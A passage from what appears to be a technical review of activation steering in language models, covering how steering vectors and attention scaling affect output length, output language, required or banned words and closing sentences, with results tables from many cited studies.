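Moon and colleagues then looked at individual entries of the attention output, which they call hidden units. In Llama-2-13B-Chat there are 5,120 of them. When the prompt gave both the length of the original sentence and the target length, the best single unit predicted the count with an R² of 0.38, so the count was spread over many units. They multiplied the units that predicted it best by a constant while the model wrote. For a sentence about a football player who might miss a match, multiplying the top ten had these effects:

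| Factor | Words in the summary |
| --- | --- |
| −10 | 19 |
| −5 | 10 |
| 1 (no change) | 7 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 |

Multiplying the units that predicted the count worst hardly changed the length. This is a useful control, which the steering experiment on GSM8K lacks. The units that did change the length also affected it in translation and story writing.

These units are at most part of the model's count of how much it has written, or they affect length in some other way. If they were its only counter, multiplying them by five should make the model stop about five times sooner, but it removed only one word of seven. The method was also fragile. With a factor of −10, which should have lengthened the text, one nine-word summary became just "S." Without additional training, the method failed in models whose attention heads share keys and values to save memory, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

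The count so far and the expected length appear at different layers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, asked models for texts of a given number of words and tried to predict the final length from activations at the first and last tokens of the text. At the last token, the final length equals the count so far, and in Qwen2.5-7B it could be predicted from about layer 2 onward. At the first token, the model has written almost nothing, so any prediction has to come from the expected or requested length, and this became possible only around layer 10.

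Zhang and colleagues interpret the result at the first token as planning, and report that it was strongest in a model they had trained to follow length requests. But in such a model the final length is close to the number in the prompt, so a probe could predict the length well by decoding the requested number, even if the training hadn't improved any plan.

### Steering toward brevity

Stolfo and colleagues tried to control the requested length limit. They used the general brevity vector mentioned earlier, because users can ask for too many different lengths, in sentences, words or lines, to compute a vector for each. They computed this vector from instructions that contain no number, such as "The answer should be brief", and added it at different strengths.

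Over 50 requests, stronger steering made Phi-3's answers shorter. For a request to write a movie plot, the results were:

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

A strength of 20 gives three sentences in this example, but the same strength might give one or six on another request. Stolfo and colleagues note that there is no one-to-one mapping between strength and the number of sentences. Even in this example, the answer got one sentence longer when the strength rose from 5 to 10.

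They also tested the vector together with written limits. They added "at most n sentences" to 200 requests, with n from 1 to 5, and steered with a strength of 20. The model kept to the limit significantly more often for all five values. But the strength was the same for every n, so it can't have specified which limit to follow. Anything that makes answers shorter will bring more of them under a maximum.

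### Why "exactly three" is harder than "at most three"

A simple calculation shows how little a general push can do for an exact number. Suppose that steering gives the model a fixed probability p of stopping at the end of each sentence, however many it has already written. Then

P(at most 3 sentences) = 1 − (1 − p)³

P(exactly 3 sentences) = (1 − p)²p

| p | Average number of sentences | At most 3 | Exactly 3 |
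| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5 | 49% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 99% | 3% |

A stronger push toward stopping always makes the model more likely to satisfy "at most 3", but no value of p gives exactly three sentences more than 15% of the time. To do better, the model has to be unlikely to stop after the first two sentences and likely to stop after the third, so its probability of stopping has to depend on the count. Something in the model therefore has to compare the count with the limit. A vector of constant strength could still set an exact length, but only by changing the limit used in that comparison.

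Real models don't stop at random, and a movie plot has a natural end, but the calculation still explains why staying within an "at most" limit is weak evidence that a vector can set a number. A vector that made every answer one sentence long would score high on a benchmark that tests only maximum lengths.

The appendix to the paper by Stolfo and colleagues has a better test. They computed a separate vector from "Answer using n sentences" for each n from 1 to 5 and added it, again with a strength of 20, to prompts containing the same instruction. The share of answers with exactly n sentences rose significantly for four of the five values. For n = 4, the answers became more concentrated at four sentences, which wouldn't happen if the vector only made answers shorter.

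This supports the view that each value has its own vector, v(n), but it isn't conclusive because the number was also in the prompt. The vector could have encoded either the 4 itself or something like "follow the length instruction closely", with attention heads retrieving the 4 from the prompt.

### Whether the vector contains the number

Stolfo and colleagues also plotted their length vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for brief answers were at one end of the plot and those for answers of more than two sentences were at the other, which suggests that the vectors contain some information about n. However, they made the plot with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighboring points together but can distort the distances between others, so a curve in the original space could look like a line in the plot.

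In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-it to compare the features most active at the last token of the prompt when the instruction asked for one, two or three sentences. The ten most active features for two sentences were the same as for three, in a slightly different order. Seven of them were also in the top ten for one sentence. Some, such as features 2967 and 1377, weren't in the top ten when the prompt had no length instruction.

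So the model seems to represent the presence of a length instruction in much the same way for each number. This counts against a separate set of features for each number, at least among the most active features. The model could still use a general vector and store the number elsewhere, or encode the number in the strengths of a shared set of features, since a list of the most active features doesn't show how their strengths change. The number could also be in weaker features.

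Steering with these features added little to the written instruction. When asked for exactly two sentences, the model complied 60% of the time without steering and 67% with a difference-in-means vector. The percentages are multiples of 1/43, so this gain is three answers. In a second set of prompts, the best gain from any feature was four answers out of 44, and several vectors made compliance worse. The autoencoder feature and the difference-in-means vector for length had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.52 for languages and formats such as "use capital letters", so the two methods agreed much less on a direction for length.

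*Controllable Mathematical Reasoning via Self-Optimizing Thought Vectors* (2025) found a similar contrast with vectors trained to control how a model reasons. The output matched the requested depth of reasoning in 81.3% of cases and the requested length in 2.7%. The paper suggests that length needs a different mechanism.

None of these studies used a vector alone to make a model write a requested number of sentences or words. The evidence for a linear representation is strongest for the expected length, since linear probes can read it and adding a direction can change it. However, the direction is partly specific to the dataset, and its effect isn't proportional to its strength. The count so far is easy to read, but a curve describes it better than a straight line in the one case where researchers examined its shape closely. There is no good evidence for or against a linear representation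 of the requested limit.

The missing experiment is simple. Researchers could add v(4) to a request that says nothing about length and to one that asks for two sentences. If the model wrote four sentences both times, the vector would contain the number. They could then try the point halfway between v(2) and v(6), and a point the same distance beyond v(6). Answers of four and eight sentences would support the idea that the vectors lie on a straight line and that position along it encodes n. If only the vectors computed for particular values worked, each value would have its own vector, or the values might lie on a curve.

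### What training can do

Steering vectors may control length poorly because the models themselves do. Zhang and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on requests for texts of up to 4,000 words. Before any extra training, the lengths were off by an average of 31% to 45%. If a model has never learned to compare a count with a limit accurately, a steering vector can't add that ability.

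Their method, LARFT, trains the model in two ways at once. It rewards each text according to how close it came to the requested length c:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c|/c)

where L is the actual number of words. A text of 80 words in response to a request for 100 gets 0.8. The method also shows the model its own texts and trains it to state how many words they contain. Together, these reduced the average deviation to between 11% and 20%.

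Training a model only to count the words in its texts barely changed how well it followed length requests. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. But when Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for hitting the target length, the models already trained to count scored about 4 points higher on average than those trained on the reward alone. Better counting seems to help only once the model has learned to use the count to decide when to stop.

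## Output languages: choosing one value from a fixed list

"Answer in {language}" should suit the linear view better than any other rule with an argument. A model writes a few dozen languages well, so a researcher can compute a vector for each one, using translations to change the language while keeping the content the same. The rule also applies to every word in the same way, so unlike with a sentence limit, the model doesn't have to keep count. If adding vectors failed for this rule, there would be little reason to expect it to work for other arguments.

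### Moving a model between two languages

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether a single direction can switch a model from one language to another. The experiments used seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and produced about 1.32 million short texts.

To find the direction, Srivastav ran each model on 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and saved the activation at the last token of each sentence. Principal component analysis then gave the 150 directions along which these activations varied most. Srivastav chose the one with the largest gap between the two languages' averages, relative to their spread, and called it the language axis, d. Steering adds a multiple of it:

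h → h + αΔd

Here Δ is the average gap between the two languages' activations along d, so α = 1 moves an activation by that gap.

With English prompts, Qwen 3.5-2B wrote almost no Chinese. Steering it toward Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while a random vector of the same length gave 0.027. With Chinese prompts, the share was 0.890 without steering. Steering toward English reduced it to 0.001, while a random vector left it at 0.866. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. But random vectors shifted some larger Qwen models toward English, which suggests that English is partly a default that models return to when something disturbs their activations.

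Steering toward English was also easier than steering away from it. Srivastav measured the share of steered texts, over all layers and strengths, that were in the target language and not repetitive. This share was higher toward English in all eight combinations of model and language pair. The gap ranged from 0.345 toward English against 0.209 away from it in Gemma-4-12B to 0.825 against 0.066 in Qwen 3.5-9B. Neither direction was consistently easier between Chinese and Spanish. The vectors for the two directions are exact opposites, so the asymmetry must come from the activations they are added to or from how later layers process the result.

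Srivastav also ablated the axis while Qwen 3.5-2B answered Chinese prompts. This changed little in early and middle layers, but in the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.176. Srivastav describes this as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the axis is strictly necessary. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the ablation itself pushes the model moderately toward English, because it sets the position along the axis to its average over both languages, halfway between Chinese and English.

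The best layers varied with the model, the language pair and the direction. In all 20 sweeps through a model's full depth, strong steering in late layers made the text repetitive or otherwise broken, typically starting about three quarters of the way through. A count of Chinese characters can't detect this, so Srivastav also gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 easy science questions:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Correct answers |
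| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asks for Chinese | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy under moderate steering came from badly formatted answers. Of the 174 answers with a valid format, 92.5% were correct. Under strong steering, no answers had a valid format.

These results are good evidence for the linear view, but only for a binary trait. An axis from English to Chinese has no argument that could be set to a third language. To assess the rule "answer in {language}", we also need to know how the vectors for many languages relate to each other.

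### A shared part and a part for each language

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, built such a set of vectors from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all sentences in a language l, leaving out the first token of each, to get v(l). They then averaged v(l) over all the languages to get c. Since every language has the same sentences, c should contain their content and whatever else the languages have in common. What remains is the vector for the language itself:

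r(l) = v(l) − c

Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for English, (4, 4) for French and (7, 4) for Hindi. Then c is (5, 3), and the language vectors are (−1, −2), (−1, 1) and (2, 1). Sterz and colleagues add a multiple of r(French) to keep a model answering French questions in French. To get a Hindi answer to an English question, they add a multiple of r(Hindi) − r(English), which is (3, 3). This pushes the model toward Hindi and away from English.

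In that second case c cancels out, because r(Hindi) − r(English) equals v(Hindi) − v(English). Successful switches between languages therefore don't test whether c is the right shared part.

The construction suggests a general form for the vector of any rule with an argument x:

v(x) = c + r(x)

Any set of vectors can be written this way, so the formula alone rules nothing out. It is useful because it lets us state the four readings of "at most n sentences" as claims about the vectors r(n), which could be multiples of one vector, unrelated vectors, points on a curve, or zero.

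For languages, the values of r(l) form a clear pattern of groups rather than a line. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, computed vectors for 19 languages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and grouped them by cosine distance (0 means the same direction). The closest pairs were Hindi and Urdu, at 0.024, and Catalan and Galician, at 0.027. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, so the vectors capture more than the alphabet. Not every group was a language family; one contained Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese. Kirtane and Huang subtracted the English average from each language's average, so all their vectors share a step away from English, which makes the distances smaller than they would be for r(l).

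*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that languages in the same family form shapes resembling simplexes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents). This fits Park's proposal that models represent categories as polytopes. The paper also reports that adding the language directions changed next-token scores systematically but gave only limited control over whole texts, so a simplex-like geometry doesn't guarantee good steering.

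*Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) trained a separate intervention for each language and found that the interventions were more similar to their average than to one another. This is weak evidence for a shared part, because an average contains a piece of every vector in it and so is nearly always more similar to them than they are to one another. The finding that the interventions were concentrated in a few dimensions is more informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that translation also changes how a text splits into tokens, how it is worded and possibly how the model represents its content, so r(Hindi) may include more than "Hindi".

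### How well the vectors set the language

Sterz and colleagues tested their vectors on requests such as "Answer in German!", where the prompt was in another language. The table shows the percentage of lines in the requested language, with the request left in the prompt:

| Model | English prompts, unsteered | English prompts, steered | Other prompts, unsteered | Other prompts, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
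| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 95.2 | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 | 94.5 | 35.7 | 76.1 |

They then deleted the request from the prompt, so only the vector could specify the language. In Llama and Gemma, steering alone produced the right language more often than the written request alone. This kind of test was missing for sentence limits.

Sterz and colleagues computed r(Hindi) from Hindi text, not from an instruction to write Hindi. Their results show that a vector can put the model into the state it has when it processes Hindi, but the model may represent the rule "answer in Hindi" differently before it starts to write. Stolfo and colleagues computed their language vectors from instructions, but reported the results together with those for other formats.

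*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared steering methods on 70 questions and 32 output languages. Its score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of how often answers are in the right language and how relevant they are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means vectors averaged 84.5, an instruction such as "Respond in German" averaged 67.7, and vectors from linear probes averaged 48.6. The scores use each method's best settings, which may favor steering a little.

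This is the opposite of the result in AxBench, where prompting was far better than difference-in-means vectors. One reason is that most of the questions weren't in English, and the model tended to answer in the language of the question. When the target was English, the instruction scored 7.1, while steering scored 95.9.

### A few features per language

Sparse autoencoders show in more detail what a language vector contains. In an early study, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at one layer of Gemma 2 models and switched the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with up to 90% success.

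In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found such features without using translations. They took 100 sentences in one language and kept the features that were active in all of them. Many of these respond to punctuation or other general properties of text, so they discarded any that were also active in sequences of random tokens. This usually left fewer than five features per language. Ablating the top two made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages. English was again the exception, since ablating its features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of English is mixed up with its general concepts.

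Steering with these features worked slightly better than steering with difference-in-means vectors. On translation requests that didn't name the target language, the features averaged 21.8 and the vectors 20.5 on a score that combines answering in the right language with translation quality. Naming the language in the prompt worked better than either, scoring 30.8. But prompting did worst when the model had to answer a question about a long English passage. It scored 10.8, because prompted models nearly always answered in English, while the features scored 19.4 and the difference-in-means vectors 18.9.

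In *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained on 21 languages steered better than autoencoders trained on the same amount of English, especially in Gemma-2-9B. Steering from one language to another worked best at layers where about half of the variation among the language vectors lay along one dominant direction. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the others, so the vectors can't all point the same way, and the dominant direction must separate some languages from the rest. The paper interprets this direction as structure shared by all the languages, but it can't be a shared part like c.

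### One selector or many vectors

A model could select the output language with one mechanism that has a setting for each language, or with a separate mechanism for each. The studies of attention heads mostly favor a shared mechanism. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that models use largely the same heads to encode different output languages, with some specialization for French. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that, in a model that answers questions about images, setting the same 16 heads to their average output for a language could make the model answer in that language, although some other part of the model also carried Chinese. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates the heads that identify the target language from those that carry the meaning of the sentence.

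By contrast, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) found that some heads mattered only for English, some only for Hindi, and some for both. Individual neurons are more specialized than heads. In *CLaS-Bench*, the sets of neurons for different languages overlapped substantially only within language families.

These findings are compatible if the same heads carry a different vector for each language and later neurons respond to particular vectors. The model would then have one mechanism for choosing the output language, but would still need to learn each choice separately.

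A trained version of ReCoVeR gives some evidence that one function can handle argument values it wasn't trained on. Sterz and colleagues trained a small function on 18 languages, with the vectors of the source and target languages as inputs. When the prompts were in English, over 96% of lines were in the right language for Italian, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which weren't in the training data. But subtracting the two vectors worked almost as well, and the method still needs text in each new language to compute that language's vector.

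### Languages with little training data

The high average in *CLaS-Bench* conceals several failures:

| Output language | Written instruction | Difference-in-means vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 57.4 | 97.0 |
| Hindi | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 |

A written instruction worked fairly well for Maltese and Georgian, so the model has some ability to write them that the vector fails to bring out. Perhaps the model's activations for these languages are less distinct, so their average points only partly toward the right language.

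Steering a model toward the right language can also make its answers worse. When Sterz and colleagues steered Llama toward Swahili, the share of lines in Swahili rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, but the share of questions it answered correctly in Swahili fell from 22.2% to 13.1%.

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, had more success with a different goal, generating training data. They steered four models while prompting them to write examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese, Javanese and Sundanese, then trained small classifiers on the results. When the prompts contained no examples, language vectors improved the classifiers' scores by an average of about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was uneven, and steering toward Amharic at early layers raised scores by 8.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered them by 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B. Vectors for the difference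 between human-written and machine-translated text helped about as much, so the gains may have little to do with selecting a language.

### Why a fixed list matters

The success with well-trained languages probably extends to other short lists of familiar values, such as common file formats, but many arguments don't meet the conditions it depends on. A researcher needs examples of each value to compute r(x), and the value must appear often enough in the training data for the model to represent it distinctly. The vectors for Swahili and Maltese work much less well, even though both languages are on the list and have plenty of text compared with most argument values.

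Adding the same direction to the activations at every token suits output languages unusually well, because the language stays the same from the first word to the last. A short list of values isn't always enough for this to work. Sentence limits from 1 to 20 also form a short list, but a model that follows one has to keep count of its sentences.

When a user makes up the value, such as a new closing sentence, there is no r(x) to look up, so the model has to get the value from the prompt.

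## Named words and exact phrases: arguments that cannot be listed in advance

Nobody can prepare a vector for every word or closing sentence in advance. A researcher can instead compute a vector for each new word as it comes up, train a network to produce vectors from written descriptions, or leave the word in the prompt and strengthen the model's attention to it.

### A new vector for every word

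In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues computed a new difference-in-means vector for each word, using 20 requests, often on unrelated topics, to which they added an instruction such as "please include the word {w} in your response". They then steered Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B on 86 IFEval prompts that each called for one keyword. Both models included the word more often, whether or not the prompt also asked for it. In Phi-3, the quality score fell by at most about 0.03 out of 1.

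The method Stolfo and colleagues used to set the steering strength for formats sometimes gave too low a value here, so they searched for a strength that worked. They point out that a word is easier to include when it suits the request, so the strength of the instruction's signal varies between requests.

They added the vector at layer 24 in both models, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers. With so little computation left, the vector probably works mainly by raising the word's score directly. The experiment therefore shows that the vector contains the word, but it is weaker evidence of how the model represents the rule "include this word".

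### Why the vector for a ban promoted the banned word

For forbidden words, Stolfo and colleagues first used the same method with instructions such as "ensure the word {w} does not appear in the answer". They checked which tokens the resulting vectors promoted. The vector for banning "fish" promoted "fish" and "marine", and the one for banning "Europe" promoted "European". Adding such a vector made the model more likely to use the word. Some vectors were exceptions, such as the one for banning "hypothesis", which promoted "instead".

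They fixed this by subtracting the vector for including the word. On 117 IFEval prompts, this made the banned words significantly less frequent, whether or not the prompt stated the ban. One prompt asked for the steps in a documentation process and forbade the word "step". The unsteered model wrote "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

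A small example shows why the two vectors aren't opposites. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures how strongly the word is present, and the second is positive if the rule requires the word and negative if it forbids it:

include = (3, 1)

exclude = (3, −1)

If the output depends only on the first coordinate, adding either vector makes the word more likely. Subtracting the first vector is the same as adding (−3, −1), so it makes the word less likely. The exclusion vector could make the word less likely only if later layers combined its two coordinates. For instance, multiplying them could change the word's score by 3 × (−1) = −3.

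The vectors whose promoted tokens are listed above came from layer 30 of Phi-3, after which few layers remain to do this. An exclusion vector from an earlier layer might work better. Still, the result counts against the simple idea that negating a rule reverses its direction. To avoid a banned word, a model has to keep some record of it, and a vector computed from the ban will contain that record.

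### When a written ban fails

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found that written bans can also make a word more likely in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told the model to answer in one word without using that answer. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

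In 27% of the failures, the ban had raised the word's probability, but it had also done so in 13% of the successes. Naming a word can therefore make the model say it, but this explains only a minority of failures. More often, the ban didn't lower the probability enough. Among the words that were most likely without a ban, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure as a case where the word stayed likely.

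The model's attention to the ban was almost the same in successes and failures. The two differed only in the last six of 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, promoted the banned word more in failures, and attention suppressed it less. Rana also replaced activations with those from runs without the ban. This had no effect in early layers, but in late layers it raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures.

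These prompts are unusually hard because the banned word is often the only good answer, but they show why a vector with one fixed strength is a poor fit for a ban. The vector has to lower a word's log-odds by 5.7 to bring its probability from 0.94 to 0.05, but only by 1.6 to bring it from 0.20 to 0.05. At most tokens, the word is already so unlikely that no change is needed.

A ban on several words makes this harder. In the game of Taboo, a player has to describe a word without using five related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B play the game with 194 Italian cards. For each forbidden word, they found the sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on that word. They then averaged the features' vectors and pushed the model's activations away from the average, without telling the model which words were forbidden.

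| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules |
| --- | --- |
| No ban | 34.0% |
| Steering away from the words' features | 55.7% |
| Listing the words in the prompt | 91.2% |
| Blocking the words during generation | 96.4–98.5% |

If the five features are perpendicular, moving the activation one unit away from each takes a total shift of √5, or about 2.2 units, so a longer list disturbs the model more.

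The steered descriptions were easier to guess from than the prompted ones. When the same model did the guessing, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of steered descriptions and 11.3% of prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserves the associations needed for a good description. But over 40% of the steered descriptions broke the rules, which may explain part of the difference, since the forbidden words are usually the best clues.

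### How averaging lost the closing sentence

Stolfo and colleagues suspected, as mentioned earlier, that averaging over many closing sentences had lost the specific one. We can see why by writing the vector for sentence x as c + r(x), as with languages, where c is the shared part. The average over N different sentences is

c + (1/N) Σ r(x)

If the vectors r(x) are perpendicular and equally long, the average contains all of c but only 1/N of each r(x). With 20 sentences, that is 5%.

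Stolfo and colleagues found a layer where steering helped with this instruction in three of the four models when the prompt included the sentence, but in none of them when it didn't. We would expect this if c starts a procedure and attention fetches the sentence from the prompt. However, the evidence is thin because they chose the layers using only eight prompts per instruction.

The failure doesn't mean that a vector is too small to hold a sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) calls a vector a steering vector for a text only if adding it makes the model generate exactly that text. The paper searches for such vectors by optimization, adjusting each one to make its text as likely as possible, so no averaging blurs the words.

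Even a perfect vector for a sentence would represent only part of the rule, because something also has to determine when to apply it. The model has to write the sentence at the end of its answer, but a vector added with the same strength at every token would make the sentence more likely from the start. Similarly, "include the word fish" requires the word once, in a suitable place.

### What a prompt changes at each token

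A written instruction doesn't change a model's activations equally at every token either. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated prompting as a form of activation steering and measured its effect at each token. They had a model write an answer with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the model on that same answer with and without the instruction. Subtracting the activations without the instruction from those with it gives Δᵢ, which is what the instruction adds at token i.

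Adding a constant vector can reproduce this only under two assumptions:

Δᵢ = cᵢz for every token i

‖Δᵢ‖ = ‖Δⱼ‖ for all tokens i and j

The first says that the instruction always moves activations along the same direction z, by an amount cᵢ. The second says that it moves them equally far at every token. (The sign of cᵢ must also stay the same.)

The second assumption turned out to be false. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction affected some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become either more or less sycophantic.

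They therefore replaced the second assumption with a weaker one, that the size of the push can be computed from the activation hᵢ that the token would have without the instruction. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), uses the formula

hᵢ → hᵢ + α · max(0, w·hᵢ + b) · z

where α sets the overall strength and training sets w, b and z. If w·hᵢ + b is 2 at the end of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the method adds 2αz at the first token and nothing at the second. One version, S-PSR, does this at a single layer. The other is A-PSR, the strongest method in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, which does it at every layer with a different direction for each.

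Heyman and Vandeputte trained the method to reproduce either the activations or the text of answers in which the prompt had worked. For sycophancy, A-PSR matched the prompted activations very well, and from layer 10 onward it came closer to them than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. A direction with a variable strength therefore describes at least one binary trait well.

### Scores with and without arguments

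The variable strength also made a large difference on IFEval's format and language instructions. With the instruction removed from the prompt, a constant vector trained at one layer to reproduce the text averaged 14% compliance across four models. S-PSR, trained the same way at the same layers, averaged 62%.

Heyman and Vandeputte then repeated the evaluation without five types of instruction that take arguments. Four of these set a number, of sections, bullet points, highlighted passages or capitalized words, and the fifth sets the closing sentence. They kept the language instructions, since each language had its own vector. The table compares writing the instruction in the prompt with using A-PSR instead, again trained to reproduce the text:

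| Model | All types: prompt | All types: A-PSR | Without the five: prompt | Without the five: A-PSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 69.0% | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 67.8% | 77.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 71.9% | 85.4% | 78.1% |

Without the five types, A-PSR's average rises from 68% to 76%, while the average for prompting hardly changes. A-PSR then beats prompting in three models instead of one.

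We estimate from these averages that compliance on the five types is about 73% or 74% with prompting. For A-PSR, our estimate is 55% if the averages count all languages as one type of instruction, and 34% if they count each language separately.

A-PSR was unlikely to do well on these instructions because it learned one set of directions from examples with different numbers of sections and had no information about which number to use in the test. The gap therefore shows that one vector for each type of rule isn't enough when the rule takes an argument, but not that a vector for "three sections" would fail.

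The scores with the instruction back in the prompt fit this explanation. Adding S-PSR to the written instruction raised average compliance over all types from 72% to 88%. For the five types, the same backward calculation gives between 76% and 83%, compared with 73% or 74% for the prompt alone. So the learned vector seems to help a little with these rules once the model can read the argument in the prompt.

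For several types of instruction, training to reproduce the prompted activations made almost no progress. This suggests that the first assumption also fails and that these instructions move activations along more than one direction. Heyman and Vandeputte propose using several directions at each layer. Training on the text usually worked better for IFEval, but it only requires the right output, so its success doesn't show that the model represents the instruction in the same way.

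### Producing a vector from a description

If each value needs its own vector, a network could learn to produce the vectors. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn a description, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. The network starts as a copy of the model it will steer. The best version omits some of the last layers and also reads the steered model's activations on the user's request, so it can produce different vectors for the same description when the requests differ.

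They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions from AxBench, the steering benchmark described earlier, and tested it on 500 descriptions from the training set and 500 new ones. Scores run from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, seen | Gemma 2 2B, new | Gemma 2 9B, seen | Gemma 2 9B, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reading the description and the request | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
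| HyperSteer, reading only the description | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for each description | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

The best version scored higher on new descriptions than ReFT-r1 did on descriptions it had been trained on. Each doubling of the number of training descriptions raised the best version's score on new descriptions by about the same amount.

However, the descriptions are labels of sparse autoencoder features, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" or "proper nouns and names", so a new description is a new topic. The test doesn't include rules like "use the word w exactly twice" or "end with this sentence", where the network would have to copy an exact value into the vector. A model can score well on "legal terminology" by using any of hundreds of words, but it can follow "end with this sentence" only by producing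 that exact sentence.

Later methods leave the same question open. Yang and colleagues describe FLAS, which moves activations along a learned flow that depends on a written concept. *MetaSteer* (2026) also adapts its steering to the context, and its concepts include mentioning music, using Markdown headings and putting at least one emoji in every sentence. The number in the emoji rule is a fixed part of the concept.

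Such a network could in principle handle arguments, because it reads the text of the description, including the number or word. To test this, researchers could train it on "answer in n sentences" for some values of n and test it on others, or train it on thousands of closing sentences and test it on new ones. The version that reads only the description is weaker in both models, but it would be the better test of the linear view because it has to put the whole rule into one vector that works for every request.

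### Leaving the argument in the prompt

Attention scaling avoids having to put an argument into a vector. It leaves the instruction in the prompt and makes the model attend to it more strongly. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) presents one such method, DIRECTER.

DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. This also multiplies those tokens' attention scores by 100, because each score is a dot product with a key. Suppose a head gives an instruction token a score of 0.03 and the only other token a score of 0.5. The instruction token then gets 38% of the head's attention. Scaling raises its score to 3 and its share to 92%. If the original score had been −0.03, scaling would have reduced its share from 37% to 3%. The method therefore amplifies the positive or negative scores that each head already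 gives the instruction, without specifying what the instruction means.

Too much of this damages the text, so DIRECTER checks every token. It computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without scaling, and accepts the scaled version only if

p(scaled choice) ≥ 0.5 · p(normal choice)

where both probabilities come from the unscaled model. If the normal choice has a probability of 0.5, the scaled choice needs at least 0.25. Otherwise, DIRECTER halves the number of layers in which it scales the keys and tries again, keeping the layers where scaling affects the model most. If no setting passes, it uses the normal probabilities.

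In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIRECTER raised the share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 78.8%. Putting asterisks around the instruction reached 75.3%, and the best earlier attention method, after tuning, 76.5%. DIRECTER's gains in other models were smaller, ranging from 0.3 points in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 3.2 points in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

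In one example, the prompt asked for a song criticizing Taylor Swift's "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". The unsteered model repeated the title, while the steered model wrote "We're never ever getting over this". The word "together" was already in the prompt, so nobody had to compute a vector for it.

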